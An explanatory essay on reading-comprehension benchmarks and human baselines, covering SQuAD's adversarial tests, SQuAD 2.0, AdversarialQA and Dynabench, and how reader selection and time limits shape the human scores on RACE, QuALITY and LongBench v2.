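Training on such sentences didn't help much once the sentences changed. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on them, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

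Later systems did better on AddSent without special training. When Miller and colleagues ran AddSent on their own collection of systems, those that scored one point higher on ordinary SQuAD scored about 1.5 points higher under AddSent on average, although individual systems varied more around this trend than they did on the new passages.

### Removing the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked whether systems could take a cruder shortcut and ignore either the question or the passage. In one test, they paired each passage and answer with a random question. In the other, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them, so that a system could still choose a span.

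SQuAD passed this test easily. QANet, then a leading system, had an F1 of 79.1 with the full input, 14.8 without the real question and 4.0 without the real passage. Some other benchmarks did badly. On questions that removed verbs from passages in children's books, one system filled in 55.7% of the verbs correctly without the story and 52.5% with it. On one of the artificial bAbI tasks, a system got 60% without the real question and 39% with it. Kaushik and Lipton didn't test people, but such comparisons hardly need a human baseline, because a system that does as well without the passage can't be getting its score by reading it.

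SQuAD's good result is compatible with Jia and Liang's because the shortcut that AddSent exposes needs both the question and the passage. A system that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question will do well on ordinary SQuAD but fail if either the question or the passage is missing.

Testing on new text doesn't necessarily expose that kind of shortcut either. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) took popular systems trained on SQuAD and ranked them by how much accuracy each lost on questions where a known shortcut doesn't work. They then compared this ranking with rankings by ordinary test scores, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.09 for Natural Questions,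 a set of real Google searches. One reason may be that datasets share shortcuts, so a shortcut learned on one still works on another. The same could be true of the new Wikipedia set, whose question writers followed SQuAD's instructions. Similar scores on that set and SQuAD are therefore good evidence that a system hasn't overfitted, but they are only weak evidence that it reads carefully.

Removing part of the input is now a common check on new benchmarks. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test about images, includes runs without the image and runs without the question. *EpiQAL* (2026), which introduces a set of questions about epidemiology papers, reports that several strong models, including GPT-5-mini, fell to near zero on factual recall when the document was removed. They did better on the other questions, where the answer options contain clues.

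### Newer models

The systems that failed in 2017 and 2020 are long obsolete. Researchers seem to have published few reruns of these exact tests on the leading models of 2026, so the evidence comes mainly from similar tests on small or older models.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with later revisions by Wikipedia editors, keeping only those that still contained the reference answers. BERT and similar systems lost at most 1% of their F1 on the full set of revised SQuAD 1.1 passages. The researchers then selected 234 questions by searching for those systems' errors and tested newer models on them. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o got 93.2% right with the original passages and 85.9% with the revised ones.

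That is a difference of 17 questions, and some of it may be due to the revised passages rather than the model. When people examined 210 revised passages that had caused errors in older systems, they found that the correct answer could still be recovered from 86% of them. If the same share applies to the 234 questions, about 33 no longer have a recoverable answer, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

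The same team reported much larger effects in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested eight open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on revised passages that differed to varying degrees from the Wikipedia text in the models' training data. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, one model's accuracy was 71.1% on the most familiar passages and 12.5% on the least familiar, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. But 12.5% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that poor reading wasn't the only cause. The researchers had kept only questions that the model had answered wrongly without the passage, and the instructions also allowed it to reply "unanswerable". The trend is still a reason to test models on text they haven't seen, though the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

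The closest modern equivalent of AddSent is to give a model several documents, some of them misleading. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. With inputs of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.5% when 20% of the irrelevant text was made hard to tell from relevant text. At 128,000 tokens, 1% was enough to lower accuracy from 55.5% to 35.0%. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document so that it conflicted with the others, and a language model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 35.1% to 22.8%. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning also lose accuracy when irrelevant documents come before the question.

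*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some distraction is inevitable because these models blend information from their entire input. Even if that's right, it doesn't establish how large the effect is, and in the Llama-3.2-1B results the effect varies greatly with input length. A SQuAD paragraph with one added sentence is a few hundred tokens at most, so results from very long inputs are poor evidence of how a current model would do on AddSent.

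Newer models can fill gaps in a passage from memory, a problem SQuAD's early systems didn't have because they could only copy from the passage. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B reference material that covered only some parts of a question. In a pilot with 30 cases, the models filled most of the gaps from memory, making unsupported claims at rates of 0.71 and 0.90. After Mohammadi added one sentence telling them to answer only from the material, the rates fell to 0.00 and 0.06.

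## SQuAD 2.0 and AdversarialQA: redesigning a test that models had passed

SQuAD's creators released a harder version, SQuAD 2.0, in mid-2018. About half of its test questions have no answer in the passage, and a system has to recognise these and decline to answer. The best system they tried scored 23 F1 points below people, but another system passed the human score within ten months. Researchers also tried another approach, where people write questions while a model tries to answer them, and the test includes only the questions the model gets wrong.

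### Questions with no answer in the passage

Because SQuAD 1.1 had no unanswerable questions, a system could pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. Rajpurkar and colleagues considered this a root cause of the weaknesses that Jia and Liang had found with their misleading sentences. For SQuAD 2.0, they kept the old questions and added 53,775 that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer.

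For example, a worker given the passage about the bridge at Harrow Mill might ask "What destroyed the steel spans?" The phrase "a sudden spring flood" looks like the answer, but the flood destroyed the stone arches, and the passage doesn't mention anything happening to the steel.

The new questions had to be relevant to the paragraph, or a system could spot them by how few words they shared with it. The paragraph also had to contain something of the right type to be an answer. For example, "Which company built the bridge?" would be too easy to spot if the paragraph mentioned no companies.

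For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph, with SQuAD's existing questions shown as examples. They had about seven minutes per paragraph and earned $10.50 an hour. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, because people who misunderstood the task tended to quit early.

In a sample of 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, 21 swapped one name, number or date for another, 20 used an antonym and 9 added or removed a negation. Most of the others were subtler, and 7 were actually answerable. Unanswerable questions written by people were much harder for models than ones produced automatically. The best system had a development-set F1 of 89.6 when the unanswerable questions came from automatic word swaps, 83.0 when they came from other paragraphs of the same article, and 67.6 when people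 wrote them.

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, for both exact match and F1. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 66.3, closer to that program's score than to the human score of 89.5. The same architecture had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, so the redesign increased its gap with humans from 5.4 points to 23.2.

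### A majority vote for people

Rajpurkar and colleagues also changed how they measured human performance. They hired new workers to answer every question in the development and test sets, with answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together. The workers, who knew to expect both kinds, either highlighted an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority vote as the human response. They broke ties by preferring answers to abstentions and shorter answers to longer ones.

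| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human response | One worker's answer | Majority vote of 4.8 answers on average |
| Suggested time per question | 24 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Hourly pay | $9.00 | $10.50 |
| Human exact match | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| Human F1 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

People's exact match rose on SQuAD 2.0, the harder test, while their F1 fell, partly because the two scores are always equal on unanswerable questions. The whole 2.6-point gap between the scores therefore comes from the 51% of questions that have answers. On those questions alone, the gap is about 5.1 points, compared with 8.9 on SQuAD 1.1. Voting probably explains much of the remaining change, since a majority vote tends to choose the most popular span.

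The new method is also fairer to people. The new workers' answers were separate from the stored ones, so people were presumably no longer scored against one fewer reference than systems were.

The vote measures how well a small committee does, and a typical member would score lower. That seems reasonable for finding out how high a careful reader could score, and the systems at the top of the leaderboard were mostly ensembles too. But errors in the answer key lower even the committee's score. If 7% of the "unanswerable" questions do have answers, the key is wrong on about 3.4% of the whole test, which could account for a third of the 10.5 F1 points that people lost. This is a rough estimate, because the 7% comes from a sample of 100 and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

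### Ten months to the human score

The first entries on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard date from 30 May 2018. By September the best F1 was 77.1, and in November a single BERT model reached 83.1. On 5 March 2019 a BERT ensemble from Google came within about 0.3 points of the human score.

The first listed system to beat the human score on both measures was another BERT ensemble, from the joint laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK, on 20 March 2019. It scored 87.147 on exact match and 89.474 on F1, against human scores of 86.831 and 89.452. Its leads of 28 questions on exact match and 0.02 points on F1 could easily be due to chance. But by September, an ensemble based on Google's ALBERT was 2.8 points ahead of people on F1, which is too large a lead to attribute to chance.

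On SQuAD 1.1, systems took 19 months to pass the human score on exact match and 27 months on F1. On SQuAD 2.0, they took less than 10 months on both, even though the human score was harder to beat. This was mainly because BERT appeared a few months after the new test. The unanswerable questions were difficult for the systems of early 2018, but the training set included 43,498 examples of them, and the new models learned from these when to abstain. Many teams added a "verifier", a component that checks whether the question has an answer, and put the word in their system's name.

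The top entry, an ensemble called IE-Net from the electronics company Ricoh, dates from 4 June 2021. It scored 90.939 on exact match and 93.214 on F1, about 4 points above the human baseline on each. The record F1 was already 93.011 in April 2020, so it rose only 0.2 points in the next 14 months.

IE-Net was still first in May 2024, when 65 entries scored above the human baseline on both measures. Teams had mostly stopped submitting by then. The latest entries were from September 2023, and the best of those had an F1 of 87.0. Stanford ran the hidden test on a platform called CodaLab. The *Dataset downloads* page of WILDS, another Stanford collection of datasets, lists CodaLab as retired. Unless Stanford has moved the test elsewhere, teams can no longer get an official score.

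Nobody seems to have published SQuAD 2.0 scores for the leading language models of 2026. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which ChatGPT did 20% worse than the best specialised systems. That result is weak evidence about current models, and it reflects answer format as well as reading ability. The specialised systems had learned the expected format from 130,319 training examples, while ChatGPT had no SQuAD training. A chatbot can lose most of the marks for a correct answer by giving it as a full sentence.

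### Writing questions until the model fails

SQuAD 2.0 targeted one known weakness, and systems overcame it. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, left it to the question writers to find the weaknesses. They went back to the SQuAD 1.1 format and put a model "in the loop", so that writers could see at once whether it had answered correctly. The resulting dataset is called AdversarialQA, and the procedure works as follows:

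1. A crowd worker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the same question.
3. A program computes the F1 score between the two answers. Above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again. This threshold forgives small differences: "New York" against "New York City" has an F1 of 80%.
4. If the model loses, the question is a candidate for the dataset. For the development and test sets, three other people then answer it, and it stays only if at least one of them gives a matching answer.

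With the Harrow Mill passage, a worker might first ask "What destroyed part of the bridge?" and fail to fool the model, which correctly answers that it was the flood. The worker might then ask "In what year did the bridge stop being made entirely of stone?" The answer is 1912, but a model that looks for a date near the words "stone bridge" would choose 1874.

Bartolo and colleagues ran this procedure separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. On SQuAD's public validation set, the models had F1 scores of 77.5 (BiDAF), 90.3 (BERT) and 93.6 (RoBERTa). Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five winning questions. They beat BiDAF in 59.4% of their attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%. The set collected with each model has 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions, and the project cost about $27,000 in total.

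In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written to defeat the BiDAF model. The new questions more often required the reader to combine facts, recognise a paraphrase or bring in outside knowledge.

### Results for people and models

The table gives F1 scores on the test questions. "All" means SQuAD plus the three new training sets. The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because Bartolo and colleagues allowed only one reference answer per question.

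| Questions written against | People | BERT, trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD | BERT, trained on all | RoBERTa, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | – | 86.9 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| BiDAF | 78.5 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 76.9 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 28.9 | 26.7 | 54.2 | 52.7 |

Models trained on SQuAD did far worse than people on all three new sets. Training on the new questions helped a great deal, and RoBERTa came within 4.4 points of people on the set written against BiDAF. Bartolo and colleagues warned that sets written against weak models could soon become outdated, and RoBERTa had almost caught up with people on this one before the dataset was published. On the questions written against RoBERTa, people were still 19.5 points ahead of the best model.

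These human scores aren't comparable with SQuAD's. They come from one randomly chosen person, whose answer had to match a single reference, which lowers the scores. But Bartolo and colleagues had already removed every question that all three people missed, which raises them.

People also did worse as the model in the loop got stronger. This may be because it takes a harder question to beat a better model, but the procedure could also select for faulty questions. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model's correct answer is marked wrong, and the faulty question goes through to the next step. Suppose that 5% of attempted questions have a faulty answer that no model would match. If the model fails on half of the sound questions, about 10% of the questions that beat it will be faulty. If it fails on only a tenth of the sound ones, about 34% will be.

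The validation step should remove many of these. The share of questions that passed validation fell from 88% for BiDAF to 83% for RoBERTa, which fits either explanation. Either way, a method that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong needs more checking as models improve.

### Dynabench and its chart

In 2020, Facebook AI released Dynabench, a website for running this procedure repeatedly, which Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dynabench*. In each round, people try to fool one or more of the best current models, and others check the questions that fool a model. Researchers then train a stronger model on the results, and that model becomes the target in the next round. The site started with four tasks, including question answering, for which AdversarialQA served as the first round. The target in the second round was a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the first round's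 questions.

Kiela and colleagues justified the project with a chart of how quickly models had caught up with people on popular benchmarks. To fit different benchmarks on one scale, it sets the first system's score at −1 and the human score at 0:

position = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

The chart shows that models used to take decades to match human performance and now take a few years or less. The caption's term for this is "benchmark saturation", but the zero line marks only human parity.

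The chart also depends on the quality of the human scores. On SQuAD 1.1, the best model in the original paper had an F1 of 51.0, and BERT reached 93.2 in October 2018. BERT's position on the chart is +0.05, just above people, with the official human score of 91.2, but −0.04, just below them, with the 95.1 that Miller and his colleagues got after practising. Many of the human scores from this period probably underestimate careful readers, so progress was somewhat slower than the chart shows. It was still fast, since even against the higher human score, BERT had closed more than 95% of the gap in a little over two years.

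Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021), an announcement of new features for the site, promised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate". That promise depends on being able to add rounds. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), an earlier dataset built in rounds to test whether one sentence follows from another, had already noted that its creators could always collect a new round if it saturated.

However, new rounds cost more as models improve. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a confirmed model error. Kiela and colleagues put the cost at about $1 per example, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two similar datasets built without a model in the loop. They argued that this could still be good value if the datasets lasted longer.

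Dynabench also introduced a new measure of progress, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error. This rate was 33.7% over 36,406 examples for question answering, and between 33% and 44% for the other three tasks. Kiela and colleagues took this as clear proof that language processing was far from solved. The rate shows that the models still made many mistakes, but it depends on the skill of the people looking for them as well as on the model. It also has no human equivalent, since nobody was paid to write questions that would trick a person. As of 2023, according to Declerck and colleagues, most Dynabench tasks had no reported human score.

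### Harder for every model, or only for the target?

The best-known criticism is Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken. But they argued that collecting examples a model gets wrong guarantees low scores, not a good test, because a new model can do well simply by differing from the original model, even if it is no better.

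Suppose that models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and that 40 of their 100 errors are the same. If researchers build a test from A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although the two are equally accurate. If they build it from B's errors, the ranking reverses. Bowman and Dahl worried that such tests would reward researchers for making models with unusual errors, for example by avoiding the data used to train the targeted model.

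They also objected that the method drops questions the target model can already answer. If that model always gets dates right, the test will contain few questions about dates, and nobody will notice if a later model gets them wrong.

The AdversarialQA results contain some evidence of the first problem, since the choice of target model changes which model looks better. On questions written against BiDAF, which favour neither of the other two models, the SQuAD-trained RoBERTa is 3.8 points ahead of BERT. It is 7.6 points ahead on questions written against BERT and 2.2 points behind on questions written against RoBERTa.

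Some of the questions that BERT failed were hard only for one copy of it. The original copy got none of the questions in its own test set exactly right, because the set was built from questions it had failed. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random starting points, the new copies got an average of 18.9% exactly right.

Most of the difficulty wasn't specific to the target, however. On the questions written against RoBERTa, both models scored nearly 60 points lower than on SQuAD. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested more models on AdversarialQA and found the questions harder for all of them. There were signs that the target was affected more, but too few datasets of this kind for a firm conclusion. BERT and RoBERTa are also closely related, so a weakness they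 share may not affect a very different model.

Phang and colleagues got clearer results for a related method, which uses a model to filter the easy questions out of an existing test. They tried it with 18 models on four datasets. Most models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model as they did. On the two datasets that recorded individual people's answers, stronger filters also left more questions on which people disagreed. That fits the concern about collecting mistakes, though some of those questions may be ambiguous.

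### Are the questions like ordinary ones?

A test made of trick questions may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with no model, against BERT, or against a similar model, ELECTRA. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question the model answered incorrectly.

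The researchers then trained models on each group's questions. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly scored 9.1 exact-match points higher on AdversarialQA's hardest set than one trained on the ordinary questions. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did worse. These results concern training rather than testing, but they suggest that questions written to make a model answer incorrectly have more in common with each other than with the questions in most other datasets.

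Kiela and colleagues conceded much of this. They called unnatural questions "a real risk" and suggested mixing in questions collected without a model. They proposed using several different models at once so that the test would depend less on any one of them. They also recommended testing on every earlier round and on good fixed datasets, so that a model couldn't improve on the latest adversarial questions while losing old skills. They admitted they had no way to account for future models.

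Their main argument for the method was that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when people rely on a system for something important. This is a good reason to look for failures, but it doesn't answer Bowman and Dahl's point about rankings. AdversarialQA is strong evidence that models with higher F1 scores than people on SQuAD still failed on many questions that people could answer about similar passages, but it provides little evidence about how often those models would fail in ordinary use or which of them was best.

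Bowman and Dahl preferred to fix ordinary benchmarks. They required a benchmark to cover the full range of skills the task needs, have reliable answers, be large or hard enough to detect real differences between models, and discourage social bias. Meeting these requirements is expensive too. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes far more questions than detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimated 100 times as many, although a simple calculation assuming independent errors gives about 12 times. By their estimate, a set of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions.

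They did see a use for adversarial testing as an occasional competition, in which people try to fool each of several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Every system would then face questions aimed at its own weaknesses, which would avoid the unfairness in the example with models A and B.

### What became of Dynabench

Dynabench gradually moved away from its original purpose. *Dynatask* (2022) let outside researchers set up their own tasks on the site. Facebook then handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its tests of computer hardware. At that point Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples.

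Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes how Dynabench hosted the 2023 leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of challenges that compare datasets and methods of choosing data. In one challenge, contestants had to decide which training data to "buy" with only limited information about it. MLCommons later put DataPerf and Dynabench under one working group. In 2025 MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still described the group's work as powered by Dynabench. The page also still listed Dynabench's founding hypothesis, that collecting data with people and models in the loop leads to faster progress, as an open question.

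## RACE, QuALITY and LongBench v2: how the choice of people and time changes the human score

Changing the readers, or the time they have, can move a human score as much as changing the questions, which is what SQuAD 2.0 and AdversarialQA did. The original RACE paper gives two human scores for its multiple-choice questions, which come from Chinese school exams. A leading system is 18 points above one score and 3 points below the other.

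### Two human figures for RACE

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 questions about 27,933 short passages, taken from exams that teachers in China wrote for pupils aged 12 to 18 learning English. Each question has four options, whose wording need not appear in the passage. In one passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him she can't afford the postage. She later explains that her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work, so she didn't need to open it. The correct option for why she handed it back is that she already knew what the letter said, but a hurried reader might well choose the option that she had no money.

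The best model that Lai and colleagues tested on RACE got 44.1%, while guessing would get about 25%. To get a human score, they hired crowd workers with "master" status, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. Two workers answered each of 500 questions, and they got 85.1% right on the middle-school exams and 69.4% on the high-school ones. Their overall score of 73.3% is closer to the high-school figure because most of the test comes from high-school exams.

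That is a poor result on exams for teenagers reading a foreign language, and the pay may help explain it. Workers earned $0.70 or $1.00 per passage for reading it, answering five questions and classifying the kind of reasoning each question required. At the $9 an hour that SQuAD's workers got, this would pay for five to seven minutes. Lai and colleagues couldn't be sure every worker had taken care, so they also gave a "ceiling" of 94.5%.

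The 94.5% figure is the share of questions that the researchers judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer. It is an estimate of what a reader who made no mistakes would score, rather than a score anyone achieved. The workers marked 5.8% of questions as ambiguous or unanswerable, close to the researchers' 5.5%, which supports the estimate. Faulty questions therefore explain only about a fifth of the workers' errors.

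The RACE abstract compares models with the human ceiling, but the leaderboard evidently used the crowd workers' score. According to Declerck and colleagues, the human score ranked 21st on the leaderboard in 2023, almost 20 points behind the best system. One system that reached first place used a method from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The method judges each option separately as right or wrong and picks the one with the highest confidence, so developers can also train it on other datasets such as SQuAD. *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that it scored 90.7% as a single model and 91.4% as an ensemble.

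The ensemble scored 18.1 points above the crowd workers' 73.3%, which makes RACE look long since beaten, but 3.1 points below the ceiling of 94.5%. If the ensemble and the workers each matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as they would by guessing, the ensemble was right on about 95% of the sound questions and the workers on about 76%. The ensemble clearly did better than those workers. It may not have done better than a careful reader, because Lai and colleagues didn't measure how close such a reader would come to 94.5%.

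### QuALITY with and without a clock

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tested one group of readers under two time limits. The texts average about 5,000 tokens and are mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles. Twenty-two freelance writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, read the texts in full and wrote four-option questions.

The readers were Mechanical Turk workers, but Pang and colleagues chose them more strictly than Lai and colleagues had. They paid 148 people to take a test on a passage of about 3,000 words and kept the 45 who passed. These 45 could then do both of the following tasks.

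In the timed task, workers first read the question and options at their own pace. The text then appeared for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for keywords. After it disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. They earned about $17 an hour, including a $0.20 bonus for each correct answer. They got 48.2% of the questions right.

In the untimed task, a worker read one text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Workers earned a $0.50 bonus for each answer that agreed with the majority, and pay came to about $16 an hour. Their answers matched the key 91.2% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated, because each worker's answers helped to decide the key and Pang and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who fell below 75% in a round. For the official human score, they used new answers that had played no part in deciding the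 key. They collected three for each of 367 questions and took the majority, which was right 93.5% of the time.

The same pool of workers, at similar pay, scored 43 points higher without a time limit. The untimed task took only two and a half to three minutes a question, compared with about 70 seconds for the timed one, including the time to read the question. But the ten timed questions all came from different texts, so those workers never read any text properly. The untimed workers read one text and could use what they had learned to answer 20 questions.

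The best model at release got 55.4%, which was 7 points above people with 45 seconds and 38 points below people who had read the text. If Pang and colleagues had published only the timed score, QuALITY would have had a "superhuman" model on its leaderboard at release. They used the timed answers to grade difficulty, labelling a question hard if most of its five timed readers missed it. About half of the questions are hard by this measure, and models also do worse on them.

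It's less clear that the timer picks out questions that require understanding the whole text, which was its purpose. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests, includes 202 of QuALITY's questions, after correcting or deleting faulty ones. It reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of them. The workers also thought that only 26.1% of the hard questions needed a third or more of the text, against 21.7% of the easy ones. Timed readers probably struggled mainly to find the right paragraphs. On check questions designed to be answerable in the time, such as who spoke a given line, they answered 83.8% correctly.

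QuALITY is further evidence that RACE's 73.3% isn't a limit on human reading. Individual workers from the same website scored 91.2% on texts about 16 times as long. The evidence is indirect because the questions differ, but the obvious explanations for the higher score are that QuALITY screened its workers, offered them a bonus for accuracy and gave them an hour to work.

The best system on NYU MLL's *QuALITY* leaderboard, last updated in September 2024, is built on GPT-4o. It scores 83.1% overall and 77.3% on the hard questions, while people score 93.5% and 89.1%. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o and may have closed this gap, but they came out after the leaderboard's last update.

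### LongBench v2 and its "human experts"

The paper that introduced LongBench v2 (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) already reported a model above the human baseline. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, while human experts scored 53.7%. The best model that answered directly, without a long chain of reasoning first, scored 50.1%.

LongBench v2 has 503 four-option questions on documents of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, financial reports, legal papers and computer code. The median length is 54,000 words, about that of a short novel. Bai and colleagues hired 97 people who held or were studying for degrees at top universities, most of them aged 20 to 26, to write questions about documents they had read. Twenty-four of them, picked by subject and year of study, were the "experts" who also reviewed the others' questions and supplied the human score.

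Reviewers downloaded the files and could search them. They earned 25 yuan (about $3.50) per question whether or not their answer was right. After 15 minutes they could click "I don't know the answer" and move on, which they did on 8% of questions.

The selection of questions lowered this score. If the reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, it went back to its writer as too easy. Writers also earned an extra 50 yuan if the reviewer couldn't solve the question within ten minutes and at least two of three test models failed on it. The reviewers were thus partly in the position of the BERT model in AdversarialQA, which was tested on questions it had already failed. Reviewers rejected 7% of submissions as too easy. With those included, the human score would have been roughly 57%, almost the same as o1-preview's, although o1-preview would presumably have got many of them right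 too. Bai and colleagues also sent back any question that all three test models answered correctly, but o1-preview wasn't one of the three.

The 15 minutes matter less than the usual description, "a 15-minute time constraint", implies. According to a footnote on the *LongBench v2* leaderboard, the "easy" questions are those that people answered correctly within ten minutes. With the published percentages, this is enough to work out what happened to all 503 questions:

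| Reviewer's result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right within 10 minutes | 192 | 38% |
| Right after more than 10 minutes | 78 | 16% |
| "I don't know" | about 41 | 8% |
| Wrong | about 192 | 38% |

LongBench v2's reviewers answered wrongly nearly five times as often as they gave up, and many of the wrong answers came early. On questions that compared several academic papers, the median time was 6.1 minutes and accuracy was 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Perhaps these reviewers stopped with time left because they thought they had found the answer, but a flat fee also gave them little reason to keep checking.

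The model's lead was also small. The model got 20 more questions right than the reviewers, which could easily be chance on a test of this size. Bai and colleagues also calculated scores that treat each "I don't know" and each unusable model response as a guess with a 25% chance of being right, which reduces the lead to 2.2 points.

People could in principle do far better on these questions. Bai and colleagues checked 70 of them against the evidence and found the answer key completely correct for 68, so the ceiling is probably around 97%. After making their choice, the reviewers saw the stored answer and its evidence. A question could enter the dataset only if they accepted that answer as correct, so they could recognise right answers they hadn't found themselves.

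Models have since moved further ahead of the baseline without coming near the ceiling. *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, the Hugging Face model card for an Alibaba model from February 2026, lists 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.5% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 is too large to be luck, so the test could still separate leading models more than a year after one of them was reported to have surpassed people.

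### For and against a time limit

The best argument for limiting time is cost, which was Bai and colleagues' reason. The average LongBench v2 input is 104,000 words long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read it. Doing this for every question would take about 3,500 hours. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each question earned 100 yuan an hour. At that rate, the reading would cost about 350,000 yuan, compared with 100,000 yuan for the whole dataset.

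A time limit also makes the conditions clearer. "No time limit" can mean an hour of close reading, as it did for QuALITY, or a few minutes from someone paid by the passage, as it may have for RACE. A lot of real reading has a deadline too. If a support worker has two minutes to find the relevant line in a manual, two minutes is the right limit for the comparison.

A model can take in 100,000 words far faster than any person. Under a tight time limit, people's scores depend heavily on how fast they read and search, so a model that beats them may understand the text no better than they would after reading it. Timed scores are also unstable, which makes them a weak basis for saying that a model has passed people. QuALITY's timed workers improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search, even though the question writers were earning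 bonuses for questions that timed readers would miss.

For claims about comprehension, the case against short time limits is stronger than the case for them. To limit the cost of testing people, it is better to ask them fewer questions than to stop them before they have read the text. Giving people a day for each of 20 LongBench v2 questions would be a better test of whether they can answer them than giving them a few minutes for each of 503, though the estimate would be rougher.

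Researchers who record the time could publish the score at several points instead of one. LongBench v2's reviewers had answered 38% of the questions correctly after ten minutes and 53.7% when they stopped. Their score was still rising when they were first allowed to give up, so 53.7% is a poor estimate of where it would have levelled off.

### Which readers to compare with

RACE's 73.3% is a reasonable human baseline for deciding whether a system could replace hurried crowd workers, but a bad one for judging whether it reads as well as people can. The table lists five questions and the readers whose scores could answer each one.

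| Question about the system | Readers to compare with | Nearest score in these benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Does it read better than the average person? | A representative sample of adults, scored one by one | RACE's crowd workers, 73.3% |
| Does it read as well as a careful person? | Trained or screened readers who have read the text | QuALITY's untimed workers, 91.2% |
| Can it do a specialist's reading? | People who work in the field | None |
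| How much room is left on the test? | A vote of several careful readers | QuALITY's groups of three, 93.5% |
| Should it take over a particular job? | The people who do that job, with their usual time and tools | None |

RACE's workers are only a loose match for adults in general. They were selected for their record on Mechanical Turk, which is weak evidence of how they compare with other adults, and they apparently worked fast. Trained readers are easier to find, and they sometimes include the researchers themselves, as with the practised readers who scored 95.1 on SQuAD.

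Expertise helps most when readers need background knowledge, but LongBench v2's guidelines told question writers to require no more than common sense or a little professional knowledge. An expert might therefore have had only a modest advantage over a student, mainly from knowing where to look in a legal or financial document. For the same reason, a model that beat the reviewers, even by a wide margin, wouldn't have shown that it reads contracts as well as a lawyer.

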